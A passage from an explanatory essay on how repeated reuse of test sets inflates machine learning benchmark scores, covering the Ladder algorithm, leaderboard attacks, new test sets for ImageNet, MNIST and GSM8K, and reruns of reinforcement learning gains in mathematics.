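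The two leading models on SWE-bench Verified were tied at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this is about 0.9 points too high. That is much less than one would expect from the table for 173 independent and equally good models, presumably because most of the entries were too weak to win and the strong ones solved many of the same tasks. But seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimates for the top entry ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They cover only luck in the comparison between published entries, so any private selection by a developer before submitting would add to the overestimate.

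*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that one reason selection on the test is so common may be that some researchers expect their competitors to do the same. If everyone's score is inflated equally, the ranking may still be right, but this requires everyone to try about the same number of recipes. By the table's figures for independent errors, a laboratory that compares 100 recipes on a 500-task benchmark gains 3 points over an equally good laboratory that compares five.

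The winner's curse can protect a team from adopting useless updates. If a team compares each proposed update with its current model on the same tasks, and the current model was selected partly because of luck, the update has to beat an inflated score. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that this keeps the rate of false upgrades within the intended limit, provided that the proposed updates did not depend on the test results. Yang and Chen's guarantee similarly excludes candidates that a developer created in response to benchmark scores.

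### Choices that depend on earlier scores

Development rarely meets that condition. The engineer raised the time limit, creating the second recipe, only because the first had a disappointing test score. Statisticians call this adaptivity. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) equates it with Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths and introduces an algorithm for limiting the overfitting it causes.

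If a team fixes all k recipes before it sees any scores, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the scores can be:

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

The exponential term limits the chance that any one score is far off, and multiplying by k adds up the chances for all the recipes. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(log(40k)/(2n)), where log is the natural logarithm. With 500 tasks and 20 recipes, all the scores are within about 8 points of the truth with 95% probability. A million recipes would widen that margin to only 13 points. In general the error is of order √(log k/n).

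This argument fails if the second recipe depends on the first score, because there is no longer a fixed list of k recipes. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, repair it with a tree. The first recipe is the root. Its score on n tasks can take n + 1 values, from none solved to all solved, and each value branches to the recipe the team would try next. After k rounds the tree can contain about (n + 1)^k recipes. The team follows only one path, but it could have followed any of them, so the guarantee has to cover the whole tree.

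Replacing k with (n + 1)^k in the formula turns log k into k · log(n + 1). For 20 rounds on 500 tasks, the margin of error grows from 8 points to 36, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Ignoring the logarithm, the error is now of order √(k/n), so a team going from 10 recipes to 1,000 needs 100 times as many tasks to keep the same accuracy. With recipes fixed in advance, it would need only about three times as many.

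### The majority-vote attack

A weak guarantee doesn't prove that large errors occur. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that produces them in a machine learning competition where entrants submit a list of predictions and learn only how accurate it is.

Take a test with 500 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits 500 lists of random guesses, which score about 50% each, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Whenever a list scores below half, the attacker flips every answer in it, so that 48% becomes 52%. The lists are now correct on an average of

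½ + 1/√(2πn) ≈ 51.8%

of the labels. Finally, the attacker submits one more list, which gives each label the answer that most of the 500 lists gave it.

Each list has only a tiny advantage, but the advantages add up. For a typical label, the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones by 500 × 0.0357 ≈ 17.8 on average, where 0.0357 is the difference between 51.8% and 48.2% before rounding. The standard deviation of this lead is √500 ≈ 22.4. The majority is right whenever the lead is positive, and the chance of that is

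Φ(17.8/22.4) = Φ(0.80) ≈ 79%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The final list therefore scores about 79% on the test. On new labels it scores 50%, because the guesses never had anything to do with them.

For k lists and n labels, the score is about Φ(√(2k/(πn))). When k is much smaller than n, this is close to ½ + (1/π)√(k/n), so the overstatement grows as √(k/n). Choosing the best of the 500 random lists would have given a score of only about 57%. The large gain comes from the final submission, which is the only one that depends on earlier scores.

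In the original version, Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below half instead of flipping them, which by the same calculation gives about 71%. They tried it on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them used for the public leaderboard. The final list scored far better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding the published scores to five decimal places, as the competition host Kaggle did, makes almost no difference. To stop the attack, the rounding would have to be coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

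Hardt and Recht note that the coin-flipping attack resembles ensembling, the common practice of combining several models' predictions. The attack also resembles a common way of building a recipe, in which a team tests many small changes separately and combines every change that raised the benchmark score. If none of the changes does anything, the team has kept the ones that raised the score by chance. Changes to a recipe don't combine as neatly as votes, though, so the formula doesn't give the size of the effect in this case.

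The attack also needs many submissions. With 21 random lists it reaches about 56.5%, while the best single list of 21 reaches about 54%. For a team that can do only 21 training runs, adaptivity may therefore add little to the winner's curse. Adaptivity is more dangerous for choices that a team can test without retraining, such as prompts, tools, time limits and saved checkpoints, because the team can score thousands of them.

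The risk of overfitting also depends on where the options come from. If the invented team never leaves its menu of 59,049 recipes, the formula for fixed lists applies to the whole menu, however the team chooses among them. With 500 tasks, the error stays within about 12 points with 95% probability. The guarantee weakens when the team writes new options in response to what it sees, such as a new filter or a paragraph of instructions that addresses one type of failure. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a proposal by Arora and Zhang (2021) to estimate the risk from the length of a description. They imagine explaining a model to an expert who knows the field but nothing learned from the test since its release. If a short explanation is enough, the model can't contain much information about that particular test.

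### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, an algorithm for publishing scores that limits how much entrants can learn about the test. It stores the best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed margin η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the stored score, so the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

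This blocks the majority-vote attack because random lists rarely set a record. The i-th of several equally good submissions is the best so far with probability 1/i, so the expected number of records among 500 submissions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500 ≈ 6.8, even without a margin. The attacker gets useful information about roughly seven lists instead of 500, which leaves very little to combine.

The general guarantee comes from the same tree. An error rate can't fall below zero, so it can improve by η at most about 1/η times. Everything the Ladder has revealed can be written down by listing the rounds in which it published a new score, together with those scores. This takes about (1/η) · log(k/η) units of information, compared with k · log n for an ordinary leaderboard. The tree shrinks accordingly, and the error from overfitting is about √(log k/(ηn)). The margin adds an error of its own,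 up to η, because the Ladder ignores small improvements. The total is smallest when the two errors are about equal, which gives an error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, but the cube root makes the guarantee weak for small tests. For 500 submissions on 500 tasks, the expression comes to 29 points before any constant factors. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the Ladder did much better, with error no larger than one would expect from picking the best of k random lists.

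Blum and Hardt also offer a version without a fixed margin, in which a submission must beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between the two. On a 500-task benchmark where two models get different results on 10% of the tasks, this is about 1.4 points. According to Xu and colleagues, the typical new record on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 beat the previous one by 0.8 points, so it would not have qualified. Such a strict rule does little harm in an honest competition. When Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions under their rule, the top ten hardly changed.

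*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later presented an attack that biases the Ladder, and showed that adding random noise to the Ladder's comparisons and published scores resists the attack and reduces the error to order 1/n^0.4. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when entrants have several accounts, the test must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents that improve themselves. The agents learn only whether the test accepted a change, and the method allows for errors over every sequence of decisions that could have occurred.

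Few leaderboards use the Ladder, but developers may protect themselves from overfitting by behaving as if they did. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. This could help explain why *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Hardt and Recht discuss a second possible explanation, which is that models tend to get the same examples right. Different branches of the tree then lead to similar predictions, so there are fewer ways to overfit than the worst case assumes.

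### Several scores at once

The Ladder argument assumes there is only one score to beat. The laboratories Lambert described work on about 50 priority evaluations. A recipe that doesn't beat the best overall score may still be the best at mathematics, or for someone who cares equally about coding and safety.

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Allouah and Duchi analyze how this affects the Ladder's protection. In their setting, a benchmark measures each model on d criteria, and users can weight the criteria however they like. For each weighting a user requests, the benchmark must report the best true score among all models submitted so far, to a fixed level of accuracy. They ask how many test items n this requires after k submissions.

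If the number of criteria, d, stays fixed, the number of test items, n, needs to grow only as the log of the number of submissions, k, as it would without adaptivity. But once d exceeds some constant times log k, n has to grow as √k, so a thousandfold increase in submissions requires about 32 times as many test items, even with the best possible way of reporting scores. Between these two cases, the increase in n due to adaptivity grows exponentially with d. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but Allouah and Duchi built an example in which 36 criteria were enough for each of 4,096 submissions to become the best under some weighting.

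The theorem depends on what the paper calls frontier capacity, the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each new one becomes the best, by at least a given margin, under some permitted weighting of the criteria. The paper's example has three models and two criteria, which one can think of as error rates in coding and mathematics.

| Model | Coding error | Mathematics error | Equal weights | Mathematics only |
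|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the second model improves on the first by 0.1 and the third does not set a record, so the Ladder would reveal nothing about the third. If users can also ask for scores on mathematics alone, the third model beats the others by 0.3, and the benchmark has to report its score. Each such report reveals some of the test set's chance quirks, which developers can then build on.

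Frontier capacity depends on which comparisons the benchmark allows. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, capacity grows in proportion to the number of criteria, because each criterion allows only a limited number of clear records. If they can use any weighted average, capacity can grow exponentially. Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder, which publishes a noisy version of a model's results only if the model is clearly the best under some permitted weighting. They also prove that hiding the scores and naming only the winner does not avoid the √k penalty.

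To see whether this matters for real benchmarks, the researchers attacked four collections of language model results. For each benchmark, they chose two models with complementary strengths and created thousands of random routers, rules that send each question to one model or the other. Stored results let them score every router without running a model. The final router sent each question to the model that most of the promising routers had chosen, as in the majority-vote attack. They then compared its results on the questions used for the attack with those on held-out questions.

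Allouah and Duchi ran the attack with two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only if that score was a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's results on every criterion, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The gap in the table is the largest difference between the best score reported on the reused questions and the best score on the held-out ones. In 90% of trials, the gap was no larger than the figure shown. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

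| Benchmark | Criteria | Gap in points, Pareto | Gap in points, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

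None of the final routers ranked first on the held-out questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. The effect of feedback is clearest on HELM Lite, where Pareto feedback revealed the results of about 13,000 random routers in an average trial and scalar feedback revealed almost none. The gap with scalar feedback was still 2 points, so some of the gaps in the table probably reflect ordinary differences between the two sets of questions. LiveBench had only 204 reused questions, which may be why even scalar feedback produced many false winners there.

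When a router on HELM Capabilities had to improve on every earlier submission by more than half a point, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with scalar feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback.

Allouah and Duchi caution that their attacks show a vulnerability but leave open "how often ordinary model development encounters it". The attacks used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, far more than the number of models any team trains from start to finish. The attacker was also trying to exploit chance, while developers mostly make changes they expect to help. But developers often see more than either kind of feedback showed the attacker, since they can read transcripts of individual failures. To settle the question, researchers would have to trace which comparisons led to which later decisions, then check whether the gains persist on new questions.

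### New questions from the same source

All of these results compare a score on the test with the expected score on new items from the same source. So they limit score(S) − score(D), the overfitting to particular items, but not score(D) − score(W), the overfitting to a narrow source. Hardt and Recht make the same point about machine learning in general, where they say generalisation is about doing well on more data from the same source and "decidedly *not* about doing well on data from other sources".

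A larger test therefore solves only part of the problem. If the invented team scored its recipes on a million bug reports from the same dozen Python projects, luck would barely affect the scores, and even a very long series of adaptive choices could inflate them only slightly. But the team would still favour recipes that suit those projects, and the theory's bounds would all hold even if the model had become no better at any other kind of programming.

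## Did repeated use of test sets spoil earlier machine learning benchmarks?

Before language models, researchers tuned image classifiers for years against a few public test sets, despite the rule that a test set should be used only once. Several groups later measured the effects. They found little overfitting to particular test items, but scores could fall sharply when the items changed slightly.

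### New tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10, many of which required numerous unpublished evaluations.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the original source collection, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals and hired workers on Mechanical Turk, the crowdsourcing site used for the original. They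 then tested published models from a decade of research.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features (oldest method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
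| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model had the right class among its top five guesses for 96% of the original test images and 90% of the new ones, a drop equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed.

With S for the old test, D for the source it came from, and S′ and D′ for the new ones, the drop has three parts:

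score(S) − score(S′) = [score(S) − score(D)] + [score(D) − score(D′)] + [score(D′) − score(S′)].

The first bracket is overfitting to the old items. The second is any difference in difficulty between the two sources, which can exist even if the researchers tried to copy the procedure exactly. The third is luck in drawing the new items, which with 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point either way.

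### Harder items or overfitting?

We can separate the first bracket from the second by comparing drops across many models, but not from a single model's drop. Suppose three models from successive years score 70%, 80% and 90% on an old test.

| Model | Old test | New test, if its items are harder | New test, if later gains were mostly overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Middle | 80% | 71% | 72% |
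| Late | 90% | 82% | 74% |

Harder items lower every model's score, but the later models keep their lead. If the later models had improved mainly by fitting the old items, they would lose most of that lead. On a graph of new scores against old ones, the slope is 1.1 if the new items are simply harder and 0.3 if the later models had mainly fit the old items.

Recht and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on new test sets against their accuracy on the original ones and found slopes of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. On average, each point gained on the original test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one, even though later models followed a longer history of tuning on the original.

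A slope above 1 is less surprising than it sounds, because a model near 100% has few errors to add. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this. If a classifier has skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising the average difficulty subtracts the same amount inside the brackets for every classifier. Subtracting 0.45 turns 98.4% into 95.5% and 85.6% into 73.0%, almost exactly what happened on CIFAR-10. It also predicts the new scores of the other five CIFAR-10 models that the paper lists in its main table to within half a point. Harder images alone could thus explain the whole pattern.

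The fit is slightly worse on ImageNet, where the shift that explains AlexNet's drop would leave about 1.5 points of the best model's 10.7-point drop unexplained. Mild overfitting or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images could account for the difference.

Recht and colleagues also showed how much small differences in selection can matter. Each Mechanical Turk worker picked the photographs that showed a given object from a grid of 48. The researchers drew three test sets from the same pool, based on the share of workers who had picked each photograph.

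| How they chose photographs | Average share of workers | Average change from original test |
|---|---|---|
| matched to the original's shares | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points. This variation doesn't fully explain the main result. The share of workers who agreed with a photograph's label averaged 0.71 for the original photographs, so the matched set should have been about as easy. Noise may have made it harder. With only about ten workers per photograph, some unclear pictures get a high share by luck, so a set chosen by measured share will contain more unclear pictures than expected.

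The slope also would not reveal whether tuning on the old test had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues note that ruling this out would take new items drawn at random from the same original collection, which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not have.

### The lost MNIST digits

The creators of MNIST, a 1994 benchmark of handwritten digits, prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 disappeared. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out the undocumented image processing by adjusting their own version until its training images matched the official ones almost pixel for pixel. They then used it to recreate the missing test digits. The neural network LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the recreated versions of the same digits, so the reconstruction itself made almost no difference to the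 error rate.

| Method | Error on official test | Error on 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method made slightly more errors on the recovered digits, which fits a small, roughly uniform inflation. The ranking stayed almost the same, and the one swap in the table, between ResNet-18 and VGG-11, is well within chance. Error rates tended to rise proportionally more for the more accurate methods, by 43% for VGG-11 and a third for the best model, against 8% for nearest neighbours. But VGG-11 and the best model had made only about 37 and 24 errors on the official test, too few to support a trend.

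The comparison is cleaner than the one on ImageNet but not perfect. Nearly half of the official test digits come from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, so the official and recovered sets differ slightly in whose handwriting they contain. Yadav and Bottou think this has little effect, because those digits are so neat that they cause few errors. They conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people feared.

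### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions allow the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the contest, but the private scores decide the winner. Because both parts come from the same source, a public score that is better than the private score suggests overfitting or chance rather than a difference in difficulty.

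*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000. The researchers looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average public score was within two points of the average private score, and about as likely to be lower as higher. They also examined the top tenth of submissions in the four largest contests, where overfitting should be worst. Two of these contests had almost no systematic gap between the scores, and the other two had gaps of about one point in opposite directions.

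A stricter check did find traces of overfitting. Gaps between public and private scores were often larger than random splitting would produce, especially among the top submissions, and were smallest for each team's first submission. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern, although similar submissions failing together could also explain some of it.

Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, and the researchers excluded them as special cases. One had a non-random split. The other four had very little data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 209 and 100, and recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so it is closer in size to the excluded contests than to those that support the reassuring conclusion.

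Deliberate tuning can also raise scores on a larger test. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson that drew almost 2,000 participants. One team reached first place by semi-automatically adjusting its settings to raise its public score, but came eighth in the final ranking. Its public score peaked sharply at the chosen settings, while its private score showed no such peak. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle contests, compares them with human entrants on the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfit the public one.

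### Why the damage was small

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which can all be true at once. One is that classifiers make similar mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. If two models have error rates μ₁ and μ₂ and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on a share of images equal to

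μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂).

Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models agreed with each other 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Similar models can't overfit to many different quirks of a test set. The standard guarantee lets researchers test roughly 257,000 models, fixed in advance, on ImageNet's 50,000 test images before any score is likely to be off by more than one percentage point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among the models in large automated searches on CIFAR-10.

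Comparing models on the same items helps further, because only the items on which they differ affect the comparison. Yadav and Bottou give a rule for this. If A alone fails n_A items and B alone fails n_B, then A is the worse model, with 95% confidence, when

n_A − n_B ≥ 1.7 × √(n_A + n_B).

In their example, A makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and B makes 170, with n_A = 40 and n_B = 10. The finding that A is worse would remain statistically significant even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on A's score is half a point, which exceeds the 0.3-point difference between the models. Researchers can therefore use a test to identify the better model long after its scores have stopped being accurate. However, the calculation assumes that the researcher planned the comparisons in advance, and comparing models offers less protection against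 repeated use when the test is small. On a 500-task benchmark where two models differ on 50 tasks, one must lead by 12 tasks, or 2.4 points, for the difference to be significant even in a single comparison.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) offers another explanation, which is that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels. The majority-vote attack works well on yes-or-no labels because a wrong guess reveals the right answer. On ImageNet, a wrong guess rules out only one of 1,000 classes. However, the theory assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the correct labels, and a good classifier can narrow the options to a few. The explanation is limited in the same way for language models. Nobody could find a correct bug fix by random guessing, but a team choosing between two capable models only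 needs to know which of them passes each task.

Finally, researchers mostly build on clear improvements and ignore the rest, which has much the same effect as the Ladder. They may also forget the details of old results. Mania and colleagues cite work showing that guarantees improve when an analyst can't make full use of scores from far in the past. An engineer relying on memory fits that description better than one with a complete, searchable record of past runs.

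### Hardt's case for rankings

Drawing on these studies, Hardt argues in his 2026 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not their scores. On this view, the 11-point drops on ImageNet did little harm, because a researcher choosing between two designs would usually have chosen the same one on either test.

The strongest support comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as its creators could make it. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each design's relative improvement over its predecessors also carried over.

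This is evidence about methods more than about finished models. The ImageNot study trained each design from scratch on the new data, so classifiers trained on ImageNet did not have to recognise ImageNot's images. Users of a language model, however, get the finished model, trained on whatever its developer chose.

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as dependable as those of the ImageNet era, when everyone trained on the same data. A language model may now beat a better one because it "crammed better for the test". Adding weak models to a popular benchmark that combines many tasks can also change the order of the strongest ones. And a buyer can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is good enough for a particular job, because that depends on its score.

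### GSM1k

For language models, the closest equivalent of the ImageNet study concerns school arithmetic. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of word problems that need only basic operations. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new test in the same style, GSM1k. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps, without help from language models. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 remained after checks for correctness and a final selection to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers.

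The researchers put more effort than most into showing that the new problems were not harder. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before GSM8K's release, each scored about the same on both sets. But both models were weak, so their scores could not have shown a difference that affects only strong models.

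Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8 points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. For a model scoring around 80%, chance can produce a gap of about 3 points between two tests of this size, so the consistent drops within families are better evidence than most individual results. The drops are unlikely to be due to the new problems being harder, since harder problems should also have lowered the accuracy of other models with similar scores on the old ones.

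Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by measuring how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have bigger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One exception was Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which had one of the largest drops but was relatively unlikely to generate the test problems. The researchers suspect that its reward model, which scored steps of reasoning, passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems. The Llemma models were also exceptions, showing minimal overfitting even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems.

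Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are probably not the only cause of overfitting. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or chosen the final checkpoint by its benchmark score. Both are routes to hidden overfitting, and GSM1k provides indirect evidence that they had an effect. The researchers could not measure the size of each effect because they did not have the developers' training data or records.

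The overfitted models had still learned arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from leaks. They think a strong enough model learns to reason whether or not it has seen the test.

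These results date from mid-2024, before developers applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards at today's scale. More recent evidence from medicine is less direct. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on existing exam questions and checked which questions each model could reconstruct from memory. Accuracy on those questions was higher than on the rest, by 7.4 points in multiple-choice form and by 14.5 points when the options were hidden. The gap does not measure how much memorisation inflated scores, because familiar questions may also be easier, since standard facts appear in many textbooks. When a larger model beat a smaller one from the same developer, its gains came mostly on questions it knew less well. This agrees with the GSM1k finding that memorisation does not explain why stronger models score higher.

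### When developers also choose the training data

Recht and colleagues note that models for the older benchmarks were usually trained by similar algorithms "on a fixed training set", which may have protected the benchmarks by keeping the number of truly different candidate models small. A researcher who wanted a better score on CIFAR-10's frogs had to find a model that learned more from the same frog pictures. A post-training team whose model does badly on one kind of bug report can instead commission a thousand similar reports to train on.

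This freedom may weaken the protection that comes from similarity between models. Mania and colleagues measured the similarity of classifiers trained on the same images, and models trained on different collections of tasks may agree less. A large, stable test probably still ranks recipes reliably if they share a base model and most of their data, because these conditions are close to those of the older studies.

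All these studies tested for overfitting to a test's items, the main risk when the training set was fixed. A team that chooses its training tasks can also overfit to the source of those items, and new items from the same source would not reveal this. The ImageNet results suggest that the effect could be considerable, since a different rule for selecting correctly labelled photographs moved scores by 14 points even though nobody had tried to fit either version. GSM1k is the only one of these studies in which each developer had chosen its own training data, and also the only one in which models with similar scores on the old test scored very differently on the new one.

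## How much of a reported reinforcement learning gain survives a fair rerun?

Many papers report that a new reinforcement learning method raised a model's benchmark scores by ten points or more. Several groups have since rescored the trained models under equal conditions, repeated the training, or given the untrained models some practice before comparing them, and much of the reported gain often disappears.

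### Rerunning the mathematics results

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) rescored more than 30 openly available models on six mathematics benchmarks. Two were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year.

They first measured how much a score depends on factors unrelated to training. They tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample their answers. The same model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which sets how random the answers are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on different computing clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

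For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same software and type of processor throughout. They gave each model its best settings and the prompt format it expected, and averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. The table shows how many points some of the trained models gained over their starting models. OpenThinker learned by supervised fine-tuning and the others by reinforcement learning.

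| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |
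| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the rerun found no significant gain. Their models were built on R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from the solutions of a much larger model. Most other models built on it did little better, and only DeepScaleR improved on it robustly. Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a model without such training, though usually less than the Qwen team's own instruction tuning did, with Open Reasoner Zero the exception.

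LIMR and Oat-Zero show the clearest signs of overfitting. Both gained at least 7 points on AIME 2024 and essentially nothing on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the starting model's training data ended. But both also gained more than 10 points on MATH-500 and on OlympiadBench, so they had learned something useful beyond AIME 2024.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also cite the drop in raw scores from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 as evidence of overfitting. This is less convincing, because the starting models' scores dropped too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% on the 2024 problems and 8.7% on the 2025 ones before any further training. Harder problems might also partly explain why some models gained less on AIME 2025, although DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero gained almost as much there as on AIME 2024. The researchers say FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, but by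 their figures its gain there is a little more than twice the standard error. Averaging ten runs reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the variation due to which 30 problems the organisers set.

Supervised fine-tuning did better in this comparison, and its gains mostly held up on AIME 2025. But the fine-tuned models had the advantage of learning from solutions written by stronger models, while the models trained with reinforcement learning learned from their own attempts. Fine-tuning can also overfit. OpenThinker2 beat its predecessor by 15 points or more on both AIME tests and the similar AMC 2023, but did 4 to 9 points worse on the other three benchmarks. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the developers had left these three benchmarks out of their announcement, which suggests "overfitting via data-curation". Since the model also did well on AIME 2025, it had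 probably specialised in a type of problem rather than particular questions.

### Variation between training runs

Rescoring a finished model doesn't show how much luck went into training it. A second run of the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. To show that a gain comes from the recipe, a researcher needs to repeat the training for both the new method and the old one. The standard formula for the number of runs of each is

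n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²,

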